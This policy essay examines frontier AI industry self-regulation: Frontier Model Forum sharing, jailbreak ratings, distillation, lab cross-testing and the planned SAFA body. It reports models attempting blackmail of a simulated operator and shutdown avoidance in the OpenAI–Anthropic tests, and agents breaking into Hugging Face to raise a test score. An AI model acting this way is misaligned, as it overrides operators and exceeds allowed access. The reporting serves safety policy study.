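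The Forum's examples are mostly vulnerabilities and defences. None describes a lab warning its rivals that a new model had developed dangerous capabilities. Labs may have shared such warnings, since the Forum said that members shared the covered information, which includes information about capabilities. Ding's model suggests these warnings would be the hardest to get, since they reveal much more about the sender's lead than a jailbreak report does.

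Even a willing recipient has to decide which warnings to deal with first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a method for rating cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors combine scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that produces a textbook description of malware would rate below one that reliably produces working attacks.

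It is too early to say whether the ratings work, because the Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. It is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. If assessors agree, the ratings would also make it possible to publish how many serious jailbreaks members have exchanged without describing any of them.

In February the Forum planned to pilot sharing through the channel with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier labs. In May it was still working to include them and was exploring how to share with governments. Until other labs are included, all six members could know about a flaw common to most large models without SpaceXAI or Mistral knowing about it.

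### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" by purpose, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Companies share information continually and in several directions, to learn from one another and prevent harm. Incident reports go one way, to a public authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and often because a law requires them. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering.

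The same jailbreak can lead to information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The first lab shares information when it sends the jailbreak to the other members. If a criminal later uses it to break into a water utility, the lab may have to file an incident report with a government. The response includes closing the criminal's accounts, blocking the technique and helping the utility restore its systems. A company could be good at one of these activities and poor at the others, and a regulator could receive many reports but have no staff to act on them.

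The Forum deals only with sharing, and said in slides for a workshop two days after the brief that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It recommends keeping the two separate, so that a company doesn't trigger a legal duty to report simply by taking part in a sharing scheme. It argues that companies would otherwise share less. It would also send near-misses and early warning signs through voluntary channels, because too many minor reports could make the serious ones easy to miss.

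This concern is fair, because an engineer who knows that every odd result will reach a regulator has a reason not to write it down. But near-misses are some of the best evidence of whether a lab's controls work, and under the Forum's present arrangement only other companies in the same business would hear of them. An authority could receive near-miss reports in confidence without treating each one as an offence. The brief cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have had to solve similar problems.

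### Sharing data about copied models

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models' abilities, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This copying directly affects the members' revenue.

The method is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains its own "student" model on the answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill at far lower cost. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Forum's members object to what they call adversarial distillation, which usually means distilling someone else's model against the terms of service.

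Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest public case. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

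The figures help explain why rivals would pool their data. They average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for one busy customer. The pattern shows up only across accounts, in shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. If the same network also sends requests to OpenAI and Google, each company sees only part of it. Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which strengthened its identification of the labs.

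Fraudulent accounts are a form of unauthorised access, which the agreement's "threats" category covers. But recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, so this fits the agreement only if stopping someone from copying a model counts as safety work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published on the same day as Anthropic's accusations, warns that copying a model through distillation may reproduce its dangerous skills without its safeguards. The risk grows if the copier then publishes the new model's weights. Meserole told Congress that protecting critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient and that governments should step in, partly because some of the copied models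 could have military uses.

The commercial motive is equally clear, because a copier can sell a competing product without paying for most of the research behind it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models at the institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that distillation is standard practice across the industry and that the real abuse is jailbreaking, hacking and false identities. He worries that alarm over distillation will lead to rules that hurt American academics and small companies more than Chinese labs. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

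Fortune (2026) reported that commentators were sceptical of Anthropic's accusations and recalled that the company had itself been accused of taking other people's data. Chinese state media treated the April collaboration as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). A related dispute concerns models with published weights, many of them Chinese. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warned that safety scrutiny of such models could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

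The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has established. The Forum's brief says that copying "may" leave safeguards behind, and Anthropic calls copied models "unlikely" to retain them, but neither document reports a test of a distilled model. It is also unclear how much the copying helps. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three labs yet makes some of China's most powerful models. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would help as much.

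For now, Sokhansanj supports letting labs share information about fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, but opposes new property rights over a model's answers. This distinction seems right. Catching people who evade bans or use false identities protects a model from every kind of misuse, whatever the lab's motive, while a right to stop anyone from learning from the model's answers would mainly protect the lab's market.

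Sharing warnings about model copying serves both safety and commercial defence, and the balance depends on what the copier does next. If a competitor copied a model and then added excellent safeguards, the original lab would have little safety reason to stop it, but its commercial reason would be unchanged. The usual terms of service forbid building a competing product with or without safeguards.

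The episode is weak evidence that rivals will cooperate when doing so harms their own interests. Each lab that shares data on those copying its models gets something in return right away, and the losses fall on companies outside the group. OpenAI can tell Google about a fraudulent account much more easily than it can tell Google that OpenAI's own next model can design a pathogen.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

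Testing a rival's model is harder for a company than sharing warnings, because either side may dislike the findings. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety evaluations on each other's publicly released models. Each company published its results on August 27.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some external safeguards, such as filters, so the other's testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Ordinary customers would have had more protection.

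Anthropic placed OpenAI's models in simulated situations and watched for flattery of users, attempts to avoid shutdown, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed the right instruction when two conflicted, how well they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made things up, and whether they would scheme, meaning deceive people in pursuit of a goal.

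Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including planning attacks and developing biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator when they had a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

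OpenAI's tests of the Claude models also had mixed results. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions best, slightly ahead of o3, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Which behavior is safer depends on the use. A doctor checking a dose would probably prefer a refusal to a confident error, but someone drafting a quiz might not care.

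Both companies published findings that favoured the competitor on some points, which makes the results more believable than one-sided findings would have been. The exercise also addressed a weakness of in-house testing. A lab that uses the same tools to train and test a model may miss problems those tools can't detect, while a rival's tests miss different problems.

The scores are hard to compare because each lab knew its own models well and had built its tests around them, so a poor result for the other company's model might partly reflect an unfamiliar test. The test situations were also artificial. The exercise did not cover GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released by the time the results came out, or the models that labs use only internally.

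A company can also cut off a competitor's access to its models. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after objecting to OpenAI staff using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Terms that forbid building a competing product can easily hinder safety testing unless a company makes an exception like this one, which it can later withdraw.

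OpenAI and Anthropic called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have run another. The White House accord does not require such exercises, and a direct competitor would be an odd choice for the accord's independent evaluator because it has an interest in the result. Rivals could still supply tests for a neutral evaluator to run, which would reduce the conflict of interest while still helping to catch problems that a model's own developer might miss.

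### The AI Safety Fund

Some tests are useful to every lab but unprofitable for any one of them to build. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme set up in late 2023, pays outsiders to build such tests. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences), and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

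In its first round, the fund gave 12 recipients $4 million to develop evaluations for biological risks and other dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour. In November 2025 it gave another 11 recipients more than $5.2 million for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, less than the "more than $10m" in the executive director's letter in the same annual report.

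One grant helped produce the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. This practical ability is a better guide to danger than textbook knowledge, because experiments often fail over details that textbooks leave out. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test to compare models from different companies. A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the Forum published its annual report, the prompts were still unreleased because they first had to be reviewed for hazardous information.

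These are solid results for the money, but $12 million is small beside the cost of developing a single leading model. The fund is also less independent of the companies than it was. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it until announcing in June 2025 that the institute would wind down, and the Forum then took over. The people who run the Forum answer to a board of company representatives, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed a member company might reasonably worry about getting another grant. An outside panel with the final say on grants would ease that worry. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

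### Project Glasswing and early access for defenders

Besides warning defenders about a danger, a company can give them early access to the model itself. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own code and in widely used open-source code.

Anthropic named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as its launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and published an initial update on May 22, about six weeks after the launch.

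The launch partners included Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors, as well as Microsoft and Amazon, which sell their own models. Including them makes sense because much of the world depends on their software and cloud services, and a flaw in those systems harms people whichever chatbot they use. OpenAI was not a launch partner. It had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, which also gives vetted security specialists tools to find and repair vulnerabilities faster.

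As with distillation, there is a commercial interest. Companies that spend months with a model may become paying customers, and Anthropic attracted attention by announcing one too dangerous to sell openly. It also chose who got a head start. But a restricted release costs the company immediate sales, and when partners fix flaws, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who don't use Claude.

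The organisations that most need help may be the last to benefit when flaws are found faster. Meserole told Congress that AI-assisted attacks are likely to hit small water, energy and health providers and local governments especially hard, because they have weak defences and outdated systems. When a large supplier repairs its product, a small utility is protected only once it installs the repair, which could take months if its one overworked technician updates the system twice a year.

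By April 30, 2026, little more than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute had published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A version of that model solved one of the institute's complex simulated cyberattacks. Meserole said both models followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years. If competitors reach similar abilities within weeks, one lab's restraint gives defenders only those weeks to prepare, unless the next lab also gives them early access.

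## An industry body that sets its own safety standards

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan an organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write safety standards for the companies with the most advanced models. It would be separate from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members apparently face no penalty for hiding a dangerous flaw from each other. Nobody has explained how SAFA would enforce its standards, and experience in other industries suggests that standards achieve much less without enforcement.

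### What self-regulation means

An industry regulates itself when its companies write rules for their own conduct and hold one another to them. They usually do this through a self-regulatory organisation, which may punish members that break the rules.

A trade association such as the Forum promotes its members' common interests and may publish good advice, but members can ignore it without having to leave. A technical standards committee writes documents for anyone to use. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, governments, academics and civil society groups to join one such effort. These committees have no inspectors, and their standards bind a lab only if a law, a contract or a customer requires compliance. A government regulator gets its authority from legislation and can act against a company that never agreed to its rules.

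How much a self-regulatory organisation can achieve depends largely on five powers. If membership is compulsory, a company can't escape the rules by leaving. Inspection lets the organisation check what members tell it, and publishing the findings lets customers and governments react. Fines can take away the profit from a breach. Expulsion is a serious threat only if a company needs to be a member to do business.

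In the two-lab game, a lab gains 1 by cutting corners, so a penalty deters it when the chance of detection, p, times the penalty, F, is greater than 1. Suppose a self-regulatory organisation sets the penalty, and membership is worth V to the lab. A lab facing a fine above V would do better to resign, so it never loses more than V. If V is 2, the organisation has to catch more than half of all breaches, even if the official fine is 100.

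A law that lets only members do business raises V to the value of the whole business. Insurers and large customers can also raise V by dealing only with members. Members could also pay a large deposit when they join and lose it if they break the rules, even if they then resign.

### From a federal watchdog to a private one

The plan began as something closer to a public regulator. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, proposed an independent regulatory organisation for frontier AI. According to Tech Policy Press, industry would fund the organisation, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called this a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation.

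On July 14, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a similar body in an essay. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US brokers. Labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports.

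The heads of the other two labs favoured different bodies, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Altman wanted an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's voluntary reviews could later become a legal condition of entering the market.

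His idea quickly gained support, including from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Fortune (2026). Within days the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry.

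A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. It also cites unnamed sources who said the White House had told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg reportedly also advised Trump against an industry standards body. About two weeks after that report, Trump signed the accord that Zuckerberg had drafted.

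The July endorsements therefore don't apply to the present plan, because Nadella and the others backed an organisation under a government agency, and SAFA would have no agency above it.

### What the authority would do

Only part of the plan is on the record. On September 15, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. The body's name, timetable, tasks and possible leaders come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its September 24 report.

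Those people described four tasks for SAFA, according to 李. It would support outside testing of models before labs deploy them, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, define what labs must do to meet their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides which risks are intolerable and can later change its threshold. If an industry body set a common threshold, a lab could not quietly raise its own, and outsiders could compare two labs' results against the same limit.

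Accreditation may come too late for the first round of audits. The six signatories of the September accord are to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and all of them may do so before SAFA has decided what qualifies an auditor. If SAFA later rejects an auditor, the company that hired it will have to decide whether to start again.

SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, but its planners had not settled how membership would work, so it is still unclear who would have to follow the rules. The planners did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Unless membership were compulsory, SAFA might classify Meta's next model as a frontier model and still have no way to make Meta submit it for testing.

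The working group was also divided over whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. They wanted SAFA to add tests to CAISI's, but nobody had decided how to divide the work. CAISI may have been renamed by October. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is apparently the same body.

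Sharing tests would save money, but if CAISI and SAFA ran different tests on the same model, one could catch a danger the other had missed. A government tester can also see classified information about weapons, which a private body might struggle to get.

Reported candidates for leadership roles include Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is a possible scientific adviser. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who was an AI adviser in Trump's White House until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. The planners had not yet formally approached some of the other candidates.

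The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December 2026 it had apparently not launched, and there was no public sign of a chief executive, a list of members or a rulebook.

### Where FINRA gets its force

FINRA is a private body funded by its members' fees, but its power comes from a statute. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of securities dealers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and to discipline their members. Since 1983, nearly every US brokerage firm that deals with the public has had to belong to such an association.

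FINRA examines firms, demands documents and testimony, fines offenders, and publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. It can also bar people from working for any member firm, which in practice ends their careers as brokers, and it typically bars more than a hundred people a year. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, whereas a lab expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models.

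The SEC also limits how lenient FINRA can be with its members. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects its work. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors. SAFA, as planned, would have no statute behind it, no agency supervising it and no power to bar anyone from the industry. Its members could agree by contract to let it inspect them, but only the companies that signed would be bound.

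SAFA's supporters can take some encouragement from FINRA's history, because FINRA's predecessor grew out of a voluntary group. Investment bankers formed that group in 1936, and it registered under the new law in 1939 as the National Association of Securities Dealers. Membership was optional for decades, but members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Dealers that stayed out therefore lost money, so V, as defined above, was large long before membership became compulsory.

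A good deal of misconduct persists despite FINRA's powers. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru studied the records of about 1.2 million US advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of the advisers who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. The study can't show how much worse misconduct would be without FINRA. It was possible only because FINRA publishes the records, and nothing comparable exists for AI labs.

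### Responsible Care and the missing penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1988 with Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its principles and its codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport.

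During its first decade, the programme relied on companies to assess themselves and did not require outside inspection. The association released combined results that did not show how any one company had done. It could in theory expel a company for ignoring the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using reports of toxic emissions from more than 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry, since a large plant can emit more than a small one and still be cleaner for its size. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argued that without real penalties,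 companies could use the programme's reputation to hide poor performance.

Companies chose whether to join, so members might have improved more slowly for some reason unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still found that plants in the programme had 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it.

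The same two researchers found that the programme did much better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that it reduced them by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from steady pollution. If so, an AI body with weak powers might still help labs prevent the theft of their model weights, because theft hurts them directly, but it would probably do less about risks that fall on the public.

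### How the nuclear operators policed each other

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and all of them joined. INPO sends a team, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant, and its president tells the assembled chief executives how each of them has done. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard study of INPO, describes how embarrassment in front of their peers pushed executives to act.

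Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did not fix the problems. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the top executives soon left. Rees's account suggests that utilities took INPO's warnings more seriously because a government agency could close a plant.

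Insurance adds to that pressure. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection costs money even though INPO issues no fines.

The industry's record improved greatly. A typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from 56 to 88 percent of the maximum possible. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because there were no American plants outside INPO to compare against, the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earn more when their plants run reliably. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in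 time.

### What the stronger bodies have in common

The table compares the three organisations with the plan for SAFA. The Responsible Care column describes the programme as King and Lenox studied it, before it added outside certification.

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care, to 1996 | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Required by law for most brokerage firms | Formally voluntary; insurer requires it | Required only for members of the trade association | Undecided |
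| **Inspection** | Regular examinations | About every two years, with peers | Self-assessment | Would support outside testing; own testing undecided |
| **Publication** | Individual disciplinary records | Grades shared among executives, not with the public | Combined results only | Not set out |
| **Fines** | Yes | None, but affects insurance premiums | None | Not set out |
| **Expulsion** | Ends business with the public | Threatens insurance | Possible but unused | Not set out |
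| **Government backing** | SEC supervises it | NRC can shut a plant | No agency supervised the programme | None planned |

Inspection and penalties separate the strong cases from the weak one. Fear of a shared disaster does not, because Responsible Care and INPO both began after an accident at one company had hurt all the others. INPO sent inspectors into the plants, and an insurer and a federal agency could make a bad report expensive. Responsible Care relied on companies to report on themselves and had little power to penalise them. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes and found a similar pattern. Heavy polluters were drawn to programmes without explicit penalties, where they could improve their reputations with little effort.

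SAFA would have one advantage over the chemical industry, since a handful of labs can watch each other more easily than well over a hundred companies can. But it would be in a worse position than INPO. Most US utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so one could tell another how it had fixed a valve without losing customers. AI labs, by contrast, compete for the same customers. They also lack a simple safety measure like the number of unplanned shutdowns, so a peer inspector would have more room to reach conclusions that suited their own employer.

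Brokers also compete hard, and it took a statute to make their industry's rules binding. FINRA is therefore a better guide than INPO to what SAFA would need, but the plan leaves out FINRA's most important parts.

### Objections, and what the companies reply

Some rivals see the plan as a way to keep them out. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. The cost of compliance is part of the problem. A $5 million audit would equal 0.5% of what a lab spends on a $1 billion training run, but a quarter of the budget of a developer that spends $20 million.

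The labs respond that they want to cover only the most dangerous models. Axios found that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all wanted to target this small group and opposed a broad crackdown. A capability threshold would spare most small companies, but it would not protect an open-source developer whose model crossed it if the rules were written for labs that keep their weights private. For example, OpenAI could easily comply with a rule that developers must be able to cut off abusive users, but a developer that publishes its weights could not. Open-source developers would need a say before the founders wrote such a rule, and the reported plan does not give them one.

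A harder objection to answer is that SAFA could be captured, meaning it would serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. The advocacy group ARI argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them, and that developers have already backslid on their safety commitments. Paul Christiano, a reported candidate for scientific adviser, is a respected safety researcher, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls one of the companies SAFA would judge.

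Hassabis defends industry funding on practical grounds. He wrote that testing needs top technical talent and a great deal of computing power, so funding would have to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry". Industry funding need not mean industry control. FINRA is funded by the industry it regulates, but it has public governors and the SEC oversees it. SAFA could also adopt practices developed elsewhere, which would leave the founding labs with fewer rules to write. The UK institute, for example, offers to work with developers on technical practices that could later become formal standards.

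Another defence of an industry body is that the alternative may be a regulator that the White House controls. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to such a regulator. This argument has some force while the president dismisses warnings about AI as hoaxes. But it equally supports independence from the companies, and SAFA has so far shown independence only from the president.

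Critics also fear that the authority would delay legislation. Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial crises that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*). According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said more bluntly that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

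OpenAI denies trying to avoid a law. Lehane said the company would support bipartisan proposals to address catastrophic risks, including one from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and summed up its position as "Whatever we can get through." The labs also turned to a private body only after the federal one had stalled, which counts in their favour. But an organisation with good intentions can still give lawmakers a reason to wait. The founders could reduce that risk by committing in SAFA's charter to support a law making its standards compulsory, which is close to what Hassabis proposed in July.

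## Agreements to slow down and the limits of antitrust law

The labs planning SAFA have also talked publicly about slowing AI development, which is legally riskier than writing safety standards. American antitrust law protects competition, so companies risk breaking the law if they agree with rivals to sell less or release products later. In September 2026, customers sued four labs six days after the labs' leaders discussed a slowdown in public.

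### Four kinds of pause

A lab pauses alone when it stops work regardless of what its competitors do. If several labs separately decide to stop, perhaps because they have all read about the same accident, they pause in parallel. A lab can also make a conditional promise to stop if the others do. An agreement to pause goes further, because each lab commits to the others that it will stop.

An agreement to pause and separate decisions to pause can look the same from outside. Two labs that halt training in the same week may have made a deal, or they may have reacted independently to the same alarming report. But labs rarely stop without some assurance about their rivals. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on every lab to pause training runs for six months, and no lab did. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could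 be confident the others would follow.

In 2026, OpenAI paused training on its own in response to internal problems, and no pause depended on what a competitor did. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a further pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

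Anthropic has made something close to a conditional promise. In an essay that Felstead discusses, the company's Anthropic Institute wrote that it would "expect" to slow down or stop for a time if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. "Expect" is weaker than "will", and the essay's condition is demanding because several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped.

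OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could on its own stop competing, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. At that point the promise could become an agreement between competitors. This may never happen, since the charter does not define "close" or say which projects qualify.

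In July, AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, including technical tools and forms of oversight. The signatories did not promise a pause. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One count put their number at 1,171, and *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200 by July 29. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

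### What Amodei proposed and the others answered

On September 12, Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving equally badly, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

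By "pacing" he meant that companies should continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are good enough to study and researchers learn a lot from their failures.

The plan has three steps. First, each lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it can take alone. The second would require an agreement among competitors, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it were legally challenging.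 He asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably that day. News reports describe Musk and Hassabis as agreeing with the proposals but mention no specific promise from either. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. He did not say in that statement how much OpenAI would slow down, or when.

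There was little slowing that anyone could attribute to the exchange. OpenAI's September pause began eight days after the essay, but it had a separate cause. On September 29, all four companies signed the White House accord, which does not limit the pace of development. Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation.

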